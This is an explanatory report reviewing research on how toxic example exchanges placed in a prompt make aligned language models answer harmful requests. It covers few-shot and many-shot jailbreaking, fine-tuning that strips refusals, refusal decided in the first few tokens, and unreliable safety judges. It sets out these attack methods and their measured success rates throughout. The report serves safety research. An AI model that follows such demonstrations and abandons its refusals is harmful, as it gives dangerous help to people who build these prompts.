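# How toxic examples in a prompt lead aligned language models to produce harmful output

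## Demonstrations, aligned models and the measurement of harmful output

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next after its prompt, the text it receives. Companies that build chat assistants train these models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime or for abuse of an ethnic group. Here, an aligned model is one with that training. Its refusals can fail, and one thing that weakens them is a prompt in which an assistant has already answered other harmful requests. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that twenty such examples raised the share of a standard set of harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered from 0% to 81%.

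A demonstration, or shot, is an example request and response placed before the real request. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has up to about twenty, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds.

### In-context learning and the layout of a prompt

Demonstrations affect a model through in-context learning, in which the model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a harmless example, a shop wants to sort customer messages with codes it has made up. Its prompt contains a complaint about a late parcel followed by the letter K, a question about a wrong invoice followed by M, another complaint about a late parcel followed by K, and a new message about an overcharge. A capable model answers M, although nobody has stated the rule and the letters mean nothing outside this prompt.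 If the next user sends only the overcharge message, the model writes an ordinary reply because it has no examples of the codes.

Wei and colleagues write the general case with placeholders. Call the requests in the k demonstrations x₁ to xₖ, their responses y₁ to yₖ, and the real request x. The model then receives the sequence

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x

and generates a response to x. In the shop's prompt every pair illustrates the same task. The pairs in a safety experiment usually come from many different tasks and have only their level of safety in common, so x may have nothing to do with the subjects of the examples.

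This sequence can be given to a chat model in two layouts. Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In the first layout, each xᵢ fills an earlier user turn and each yᵢ an earlier assistant turn, so the prompt looks like a past conversation. Dai and Patel (2026) used this layout in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. In the second layout, the whole sequence is ordinary text inside one user message, with x at the end. In both layouts, the responses come from the experimenter rather than the model under test. However, the first layout gives them the same label as the model's own output, so a result from one layout may not hold for the other.

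### How training produces refusals

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web. This objective does not favour refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe alignment training as the attempt to close the gap between predicting text and being helpful, truthful and harmless.

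The first stage is normally supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests together with the responses they want, including harmful requests with refusals, and adjust the weights until those responses become more probable. If uᵢ is a request, sᵢ the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and aᵢ the desired response, the training makes this sum over all m examples as small as it can:

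Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

Each term is the negative log-likelihood of one response. It is large when the model assigns the response a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near one.

Preference optimization comes next. The developer takes pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked, and trains the model to make the better response more probable relative to the worse. For a harmful request, the better response is the refusal, so the model is trained against the harmful answer itself, which supervised fine-tuning on good responses does not do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without that second model.

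Few developers publish versions of their models from intermediate stages of training. Such versions exist for OLMo-3.1-32B, so Dai and Patel could test it after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Comparing the three versions shows at which stage the model's reaction to demonstrations changes.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in the training data

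Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20. The share of 330 harmful test requests to which the model gave answers with the highest harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0%.

They named this the "harmful examples demonstration attack", which is easily confused with the subject of this report. The ten pairs look like demonstrations, but fine-tuning the model on them changes its weights, so they affect every later conversation with that copy of the model without being shown again. Demonstrations in a prompt don't change the weights and have an effect only while they remain in the prompt. They also require less access, since anyone who can send a long enough message can include them, whereas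 fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that trains on customers' data.

Fine-tuning and demonstrations in a prompt can't be compared by the number of examples alone. A model that trains on ten pairs five times, adjusting its weights on each pass, is exposed to them differently from a model that reads ten pairs once in a prompt. A fine-tuning result such as 88.8% is therefore no evidence about the effect of ten demonstrations.

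### The four kinds of prompt

Experiments on demonstrations compare up to four kinds of prompt. The baseline is a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the harmful request. The other three add demonstrations to that request. A benign demonstration pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer. A toxic demonstration pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer; Dai and Patel call this a harmful compliance demonstration. A refusal demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Wei and colleagues use refusal demonstrations as a defence and call them safe demonstrations.

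The experiment uses all four conditions because comparing toxic demonstrations with none would not show why a model complies more often. The cause could be the harmful content, the example of an assistant that always complies, or simply a longer prompt. Benign demonstrations keep the length and the compliance but remove the harmful content, while refusal demonstrations keep the harmful requests and show the assistant refusing them. Dai and Patel also mix benign and toxic demonstrations in one prompt and describe the mixture by its harmful fraction, φ, which is the number of toxic demonstrations divided by the total number. For example, 16 toxic and 48 benign demonstrations give φ = 0.25.

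A "toxic" example here pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer, though its wording may be polite. Qi and colleagues ran Perspective API, a Google moderation tool, on 100 such pairs they had collected for fine-tuning. At the usual cut-off, it flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers. GPT-4, given a usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 pairs the highest rating for harm. Whether harm in a model's responses is proportional to the "toxicity" of its examples therefore depends on whether toxicity means the share of demonstrations that are toxic or how offensive their text is.

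### Four measures of harmful output

The simplest way to measure harmful output is to search responses for refusal phrases. A response that contains "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or another phrase on a list counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues tried a list of 49 such keywords and found that it misclassified both harmless and harmful responses. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, a model wrote one that reviewed the evidence and found no link, but the method flagged it as harmful because it contained no listed phrase. Another response did help with smuggling, but the method classified it as safe because it contained the word "illegal".

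A second measure uses a judge, another language model that reads the request and the response and gives a verdict. Some judges are general models with a scoring guide in their prompt, like the GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues, which rates harm from 1 to 5. Others are trained on examples that people labelled. Dai and Patel use WildGuard, a trained judge, only to detect refusals, and report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse, so an evasive or useless answer raises the rate as much as a dangerous one. Other studies report an attack success rate, and each sets its own rule for what counts as a success. Wei and colleagues combined phrase matching with a trained harm judge for one of their two test sets, and had a person decide when the two methods conflicted.

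A third measure is the toxicity score from Perspective API, which estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. It works on insults, threats and slurs, but politely worded instructions for fraud contain little that it can detect.

The negative log-likelihood can serve as a fourth measure, this time without changing the model's weights. The researcher chooses a harmful answer in advance and computes its negative log-likelihood after a given prompt. A less probable answer has a higher value. The scale is logarithmic, so a drop from 4.6 to 2.3 (in natural logarithms) means the answer has become ten times as probable. This can reveal a shift while the model still refuses every request, which a count of refusals would miss. However, the researcher needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not disclose, and the result applies to only one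 wording. A model may assign that wording a low probability and still give equally harmful help in other words.

### Why the measures disagree

Qi and colleagues used five tools to score the same GPT-3.5 Turbo responses, generated before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Each percentage is the share of responses that a tool flagged as harmful.

| Tool | Before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
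|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (score of 0.7 or more) | 0% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier (0.7 or more) | 0% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Refusal keywords | 4.6% | 77.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 judge, highest rating | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

The first row alone would suggest that the model had remained almost entirely safe. The keyword results are close to the GPT-4 judge's here, but the two methods agree less when a model's behaviour changes less. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless general-purpose dataset, the keyword method flagged 44.6% of responses and the judge flagged 31.8%.

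Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared compliance and toxicity in individual responses. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless data and gave them requests for hate speech from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests with its own trained judge. For one request, the judge classified both models' answers as compliant, but Perspective API scored one answer at 0.040 for toxicity and the other at 0.899. For another request, the same model refused once, scolding the user in language that scored 0.548, and complied another time with an answer that scored 0.654. Fraser and colleagues conclude that non-refusal and toxicity are distinct properties of a response.

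The answer that scored 0.040 contained no insult and could equally be called a mistake by the judge. Other results also support the conclusion, though. As fine-tuning went on, the Llama model complied with more of the benchmark's requests, while the average toxicity of its answers to the hate speech requests changed much less. The Mistral model's answers did become more toxic on average, and also more varied. All of these results come from fine-tuned models, and the toxicity results cover only hate speech. They show that the two measures can diverge, but not how far they diverge under toxic demonstrations.

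Most published rates of harmful output depend on judges, which can make errors. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. The paper tested nearly twenty measures on whether they ranked harmful responses above harmless ones, and the best existing measure scored 0.823 out of 1. Judges based on language models tended to overrate responses that agree to help but then provide nothing. This is a problem for work on demonstrations because a model may copy an agreeable opening from its examples without giving any real help.

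*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judge models: on 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of them from attacks on models, four trained judges matched human labels only slightly better than chance on average. They would look better in everyday use, because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to classify. None of the attacks relied on demonstrations. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives more favourable evidence, with human raters finding 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o finding 150. Similar totals can still hide disagreement about individual responses, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found such disagreement between judges, whose verdicts correlated only moderately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree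 Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Attack success rates from two studies with different judges are hardly comparable. Comparing results within a study that uses the same judge and test requests throughout avoids part of this problem, provided that the judge's errors do not change with the prompt.

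Chance also adds some uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In experiments with demonstrations, the choice of examples introduces similar chance variation. Wei and colleagues drew their examples three times and averaged the results, and Dai and Patel tested each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random draws.

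## Why aligned models are safer when the prompt contains no examples

An aligned model usually gives fewer unsafe answers when a harmful request comes alone than when toxic demonstrations come before it. This compares the same model with and without demonstrations, using the same test requests and judge, so a model can be safer without them and still give many unsafe answers to direct requests. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 10.0% with no demonstrations to 92.0% with 128 toxic ones. The larger Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, and its rate fell from 34.4% to 2.0%.

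### Zero-shot baselines

Wei and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded against four older models when the prompt contained no examples. On AdvBench, which has about 500 requests, the attack success rate was 1% for Vicuna and 0% for Llama-2, Qwen and GPT-4. On HarmBench, whose requests include some for copyrighted material, it was 3% for Llama-2, 9% for Qwen, 11% for GPT-4 and 19% for Vicuna. The two sets used different scoring rules, so harder requests may not fully explain the higher rates on HarmBench.

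The rates of harmful output on AdvBench are so low without examples that adding examples could hardly lower them. If a model already refuses every request, the test can't show that examples make it safer.

Recent baselines vary much more. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put AdvBench requests directly to eight models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on six familiar kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and hate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) used safety questions in Chinese, and *CAREBench* (2026) used prompts that test for risks to children. The table gives some of their results alongside those of Dai and Patel.

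| Model | Source of the figure | What counts | Zero-shot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Dai and Patel | Any non-refusal | 10.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Dai and Patel | Any non-refusal | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Dai and Patel | Any non-refusal | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dai and Patel | Any non-refusal | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues | Unsafe response | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | Wang and colleagues | Unsafe response | 45.2% |
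| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tong and colleagues | Harmful response | 0.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Tong and colleagues | Harmful response | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Tong and colleagues | Harmful response | 11.67% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | *Who Judges the Judges?* | Unsafe response | 28.43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | *CAREBench* | Unacceptable response | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | *CAREBench* | Unacceptable response | 58.0% |

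Kimi-K2.5 appears twice, with rates of 0.33% and 28.43%, so a zero-shot rate depends on the test as well as the model. Results for Gemma 4 also differ between tests. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, whereas Dai and Patel report that the 31B model complied with 22.4% of their harmful requests. Both can be true, because the requests differ and a model can respond without refusing or breaking any policy.

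### Nothing in the prompt contradicts the refusals

Aligned models produce harmful output less often when the prompt contains no examples, partly because alignment training makes refusal the most likely response to a harmful request. Without toxic examples that show an assistant answering such requests, the prompt contains no evidence that the assistant will do anything but refuse.

Wei and colleagues express this as a mixture of two ways of responding, one harmful (H) and one safe (S):

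P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Here P is the model's distribution over responses, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful part. Safety training makes λ small but not zero. If λ were 0.01, and the harmful part always answered while the safe part always refused, the model would answer one in a hundred direct harmful requests. The weight stays at λ unless demonstrations shift it towards one part or the other. Because λ is assumed, the low baselines can't confirm this explanation.

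On this account, a model should be less safe when its prompt contains evidence against refusing than when it contains no examples. Dai and Patel gave models 16 toxic demonstrations, in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and 48 benign ones. As expected, Gemma-4-31B complied roughly 30 percentage points more often than in the zero-shot condition. But Llama-3.1-8B complied 10.5 points less often, at about 23%. The benign examples seem to have outweighed the toxic ones for Llama, so evidence against refusing doesn't by itself determine whether a model becomes less safe.

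Even when the prompt contains no examples, a model can produce the contradiction itself. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after further training on harmless mathematics or coding, such models can reason their way out of refusing plainly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their AdvBench comparison. Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B gave safe responses to 99.8% of direct requests, but its thinking version did so for only 75.0%. The difference was small for Qwen3-8B, at 99.0% without thinking and 97.3% with it.

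### Direct requests resemble the safety training

Safety training typically pairs a harmful request with a refusal, so a direct request resembles the training data, while one that follows dozens of examples may not. If this resemblance makes models safer, they should also refuse less reliably when a harmful request without examples is unlike those in training, and there is some evidence that they do.

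Tong and colleagues also tested direct requests for harmful help in scientific subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B both scored 0.00% for harmful answers on the familiar kinds of harm, but they answered 24.77% and 25.64% of the scientific requests harmfully, respectively. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have long covered the familiar harms in their training data and defences, and have had less time to cover the newer ones.

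However, the average scientific rates were all between about 23% and 26%, although the models came from different companies and presumably had different training. If gaps in training were the main cause, the rates would probably differ more between companies. The rates also depended heavily on the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 11.7% in chemistry and 63.4% in pharmacy. The judge may have counted legitimate answers to many pharmacy questions as harmful.

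*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports an even larger gap for three Qwen3 models given no safety instructions. The models responded safely to 96% to 99% of requests from StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and to 39% to 55% of requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The judge had a middle category for controversial responses. The paper counts these as harmful, which lowers the safe rate wherever requests are ambiguous.

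A request can also look unfamiliar because of the task around it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested this without relying on demonstrations of an assistant complying, by giving models harmful material and nine ordinary tasks to perform on it. For each piece of material, GPT-5.2 responded harmfully to an average of 3.195 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.905 for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 0.178 for Llama 3.

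These results make it plausible that aligned models are safer without demonstrations because such prompts resemble their training, but none of the comparisons included a check of the training data. A more direct test would use a model trained on prompts full of toxic demonstrations. If the explanation is right, removing the demonstrations should improve that model's safety less. GPT-OSS-20B may be such a model. Its compliance rate stayed low whatever demonstrations Dai and Patel gave it, and they suspect from this behaviour that OpenAI trained it against long prompts of this kind.

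### Refusal begins in the first few tokens

The best-documented reason comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that alignment had changed models' behaviour mainly at the first few tokens of the response. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one.

They compared two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and an aligned Gemma-7B, with their base models, the versions that have had pretraining only. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer, which they had generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then went through each answer token by token. At every position k, they gave both models the request x and the part of the answer before that position, y₍<k₎, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each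 possible next token v:

D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log [π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned and base models is zero when their predictions are identical and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10. If we group all other openings into one alternative, the divergence is about 2.05, using natural logarithms. If at a later position the two models give the most likely token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the same calculation gives about 0.002.

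In both pairs of models, Qi and colleagues found that the aligned model diverged from its base model much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as its base model would. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to more than 50% as that beginning became longer.

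The reverse experiment shows that beginning a response with a refusal can greatly reduce harmful output even without safety training. Qi and colleagues made base models begin their responses with refusal phrases like the two that began 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to these requests. Depending on the phrase, the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama-2 base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that an apology and a refusal are rarely followed by the thing refused.

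Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly changes the opening of a response because nothing in the training requires changes to later text. People who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own responses. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, it receives hardly any penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

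*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why most of the learning in safety training happens at the opening of a refusal. If the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at that position, which determines how far training moves the prediction, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C, so later refusal tokens contribute little to the learning.

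In two Llama base models, Lyu and colleagues found that these probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value ε is 0.5 and the limit is C, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. The researchers treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea. They also found that a short harmful passage could turn a response harmful even after a long stretch of refusal.

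If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, toxic examples can undo it by making other openings more likely. A direct request without examples doesn't have this effect, which helps explain why it is safer. The role of examples here is an inference, because the experiments on token positions didn't use any. Evidence from prompts with examples is mixed. When Dai and Patel gave every example response the same agreeable opening, compliance rose in two models and fell in Gemma-4-31B.

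Later work shows that the pattern depends on how a model was trained. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high divergence from the base model throughout responses to harmful requests. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that many poorly aligned reasoning models show internal signs of refusal while reasoning. These signs drop sharply just before the answer begins, so the critical point for these models may come long after the first token.

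*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research that traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, and that bypasses a model's safeguards through a single neuron. These findings also suggest that safety behaviour is narrowly concentrated, but in parts of the network rather than at positions in the response, so they don't show that refusal is decided early.

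### No toxic examples, or no examples at all

A prompt with no examples lacks benign examples as well as toxic ones. If adding benign examples makes the model comply with harmful requests more often than it does with no examples, part of the protection comes from having no examples at all. Otherwise, the absence of toxic examples is the better explanation.

Few studies make this comparison. In their study of few-shot defences, Wang and colleagues tested three benign examples, but only alongside a safety instruction in the system prompt and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals. Their results therefore can't show how benign examples affect a model's response to a direct request. Dai and Patel include prompts with only benign examples and find that the effect differs between models. Llama's compliance dropped under a mostly benign prompt, which suggests that, at least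 for this model, the presence of examples alone does not remove the protection.

### Prompts that are safer than an empty one

A prompt without examples can look safer than it is when compared only with prompts that contain toxic examples. DeepSeek-7B-Chat gave unsafe responses to 45.2% of direct AdvBench requests, so its refusals were unreliable even without examples. On three CAREBench prompts, all seven models failed in at least two of three runs.

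A better system prompt can make such models safer. The Qwen3 experiments with WildChat requests also tested adding one sentence to the system prompt to remind the model not to answer questions that violate regulations. With this reminder, Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses to the WildChat requests rose from 38.83% to 63.67%, and its average over five safety benchmarks, some of which include jailbreaks, rose from 65.66% to 77.85%. But its average rate of refusing acceptable requests about doubled, from 6.04% to 12.53%.

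Refusal demonstrations might also make a weakly aligned model safer. Wei and colleagues found that one or two of them made models safer against jailbreaks, but they didn't test direct requests. In their mixture equation, a weakly aligned model has a larger λ, so refusal demonstrations can lower its probability of harmful output more. They can't make a model safer if it already refuses every harmful request.

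## How harmful responses increase with the number of toxic demonstrations

*Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that a few toxic examples could override a model's safety training, although it was not designed to study this. It tested 15 models with Chinese prompts about insults, crime, discrimination and other risks. To expand the set of hand-written test prompts, the researchers showed GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, three of them at a time and had it continue the list. In the insult category, they found that it always produced very toxic text after toxic examples. ChatGPT also had the highest overall safety score in their ranking, at 98.37 out of 100.

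Sun and colleagues mention the effect of toxic examples only in passing. They report no rate of harmful responses and didn't vary the number of examples. Their prompt also told the model to list insulting sentences, so the instruction may have mattered as much as the examples. The examples were single sentences rather than requests paired with responses. To measure the effect of the number of toxic demonstrations, researchers need to test the same requests after different numbers of demonstrations.

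### From one demonstration to twenty

Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and three open models of about seven billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen). They picked 20 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, paired them with harmful answers, and placed between 1 and 20 of these pairs before each test request. To score the responses, they combined phrase matching with a trained judge for AdvBench and used the benchmark's own judge for HarmBench. The table shows the attack success rates.

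| Demonstrations | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama-2, AdvBench | Qwen, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | Vicuna, HarmBench | Llama-2, HarmBench | Qwen, HarmBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 24% | 19% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 59% | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 60% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
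| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% | 62% | – | 53% | 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% | – | – | – | 65% |

A dash means the demonstrations did not fit into the model's context window, the longest text it can process at once. The open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens, and Llama-2's long system prompt took up part of that.

On AdvBench, GPT-4's rate of harmful responses rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. The first five demonstrations raised it by only one percentage point, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that GPT-4 was almost immune. The next five raised it by 45 points, the five after that by 33, and the last five by two.

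The rate of harmful responses rose fastest at different numbers of demonstrations for different models. Qwen's rate rose by 42 percentage points between one and five demonstrations, but by only 12 over the next ten. Vicuna's rate rose quickly almost from the start. A single demonstration raised it from 1% to 8%, and it then climbed by about nine points per demonstration until it levelled off near 90%.

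The evidence that harmful response rates level off is weaker than the evidence that they rise steeply. GPT-4's apparent plateau on AdvBench rests on one small increase, from 79% to 81%, and its rate on HarmBench was still rising by two percentage points per demonstration when the experiment ended. Qwen levelled off at around 50%, too low to be explained by the 100% limit. Perhaps it refused some requests whatever the prompt contained, or gave answers too poor to count as harmful.

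The demonstrations came from AdvBench, so they probably resembled the AdvBench test requests more than the HarmBench ones. This may have made the rise on AdvBench steeper, but it can't explain the whole effect, because all four models' rates also rose on HarmBench. Wei and colleagues prove a theorem about how many demonstrations are enough, but it can't be used to predict the percentages in the table because it depends on quantities they didn't measure.

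### From five demonstrations to hundreds

When Wei and colleagues published their results, developers were already building models that could process far longer prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used these longer prompts to test hundreds of demonstrations. They tested Claude 2.0 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 2 70B from Meta, and Mistral 7B from Mistral. They wrote the demonstrations and the test request as one dialogue and sent it as a single message.

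The experiments tested three kinds of harmful behaviour. The malicious-use test used requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, and a classifier trained to detect refusals judged whether the model had complied. The personality test asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and counted an answer as harmful if it expressed the trait. The insult test used ordinary questions, which the assistant in the examples answered with abuse. Only the malicious-use test clearly used toxic demonstrations as defined here. The insult test shows how readily a model copies harmful answers to harmless questions.

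Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. Five demonstrations had no effect on it, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality and insult tests, the model adopted the harmful behaviour almost completely. On malicious use, the harmful response rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Even with 205 demonstrations, however, the attack success rate for malicious requests involving deception was only 61%.

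All five models adopted the harmful behaviour on the personality test with about 128 demonstrations. This is weaker evidence of how models respond to dangerous requests than the malicious-use results, because the test's yes-or-no answers take no skill to produce and give nobody practical help.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and the HarmBench requests. It reached similar conclusions and found that prompting with many demonstrations was more effective than the other attacks in that benchmark.

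### The power law

Besides success rates, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers. They averaged it over many test requests and found that it followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and NLL(n) is the average negative log-likelihood after n of them. The researchers fit K, C and α to the measurements. K is the value that NLL(n) approaches as n grows, and C is the height of the curve above K when n is 1. A larger exponent α means that the curve falls faster, so the model learns faster from the examples.

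The power law becomes a straight line if we subtract K from both sides and take logarithms:

log(NLL(n) − K) = log C − α · log n

On a log-log plot, the line starts at C and has a slope of −α. Researchers can measure the slope with small numbers of demonstrations and extend the line to estimate how many would produce a given probability of harm. But they have to assume the law holds beyond their measurements, and a floor may not be visible until n is large. The formula has no finite value at n = 0, so it can't replace a zero-shot test.

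Suppose C = 12, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (invented values). A negative log-likelihood of x corresponds to a probability of e^(−x).

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 16 | 3 | 5% |
| 64 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 256 | 0.75 | 47% |

Every time the number of demonstrations quadruples, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful response halves. If K, the lower limit of the negative log-likelihood, were 0.5 instead of 0, the probability of that response could never exceed 61%, however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

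### Why a smooth law can look like a sudden rise

The middle column of this table falls steadily and the same law applies throughout, but to a researcher who counted harmful answers, the model would seem unaffected at first and then suddenly vulnerable. If the researcher tested 100 requests, each with the probabilities above, the expected number of harmful answers would be close to zero with one or four demonstrations, 5 with 16, 22 with 64 and 47 with 256.

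The change is even sharper if the model always gives its most probable response. If it can give only one harmful answer or one refusal, it refuses until the harmful answer's probability passes 50%, which happens at about 300 demonstrations with these numbers. If every request had the same curve, the success rate would jump from 0% to 100% at that point. Real requests differ, so some switch earlier than others and the overall rate rises more gradually.

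This could explain why five demonstrations had no visible effect on Claude 2.0, and why GPT-4's rate in the experiment by Wei and colleagues barely changed at first and then rose steeply. The explanation is untested for GPT-4, because they measured only success rates.

The negative log-likelihood gives a close estimate of the success rate for a yes-or-no question, where the harmful answer is a single word, but not for longer answers. In the malicious-use test, Anil and colleagues report values in the hundreds, which means the model has practically no chance of producing that exact text, with or without demonstrations. It may still give a harmful answer in other words.

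Part of the fall may also come from the model learning the style of the demonstrations. In most of the experiments, the demonstrations and the chosen answers came from the same source, so a model that picked up this style would assign the chosen answers a higher probability even if it became no more likely to comply with harmful requests. The rise in success rates shows that compliance did increase, but the exponent measures how fast the model learns everything the examples have in common, including their style.

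Dai and Patel model the compliance rate itself, using logistic regression. With toxic demonstrations only, their equation for the compliance rate P becomes

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1)

where N_h is the number of toxic demonstrations, β₀ fixes the zero-shot rate and β₁ the strength of the effect. With invented values of −4 for β₀ and 1.5 for β₁, the compliance rate would be 2% with no demonstrations, 13% with 3, 54% with 15, 90% with 63 and 99% with 255. This curve also has a slow start, a steep middle and a ceiling when the number of demonstrations is on a logarithmic scale. Dai and Patel used the equation to test whether benign demonstrations matter, and did not compare its fit with that of a power law.

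### Power laws for harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve for tasks unrelated to harm. They gave the model increasing numbers of solved examples from six standard datasets, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer again fell roughly as a power law. In its summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic compares the two sets of curves for Claude 2.0 and writes that the pattern appears to be "a general property of in-context learning".

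Toxic demonstrations may work through the same mechanism that lets a model learn from examples of any kind. If so, a developer could hardly remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. Anil and colleagues call the similar curves for toxic and harmless demonstrations "some evidence" for a shared mechanism. The evidence is limited because different mechanisms can produce power laws. They derive similar curves from two different mechanisms in a simplified model.

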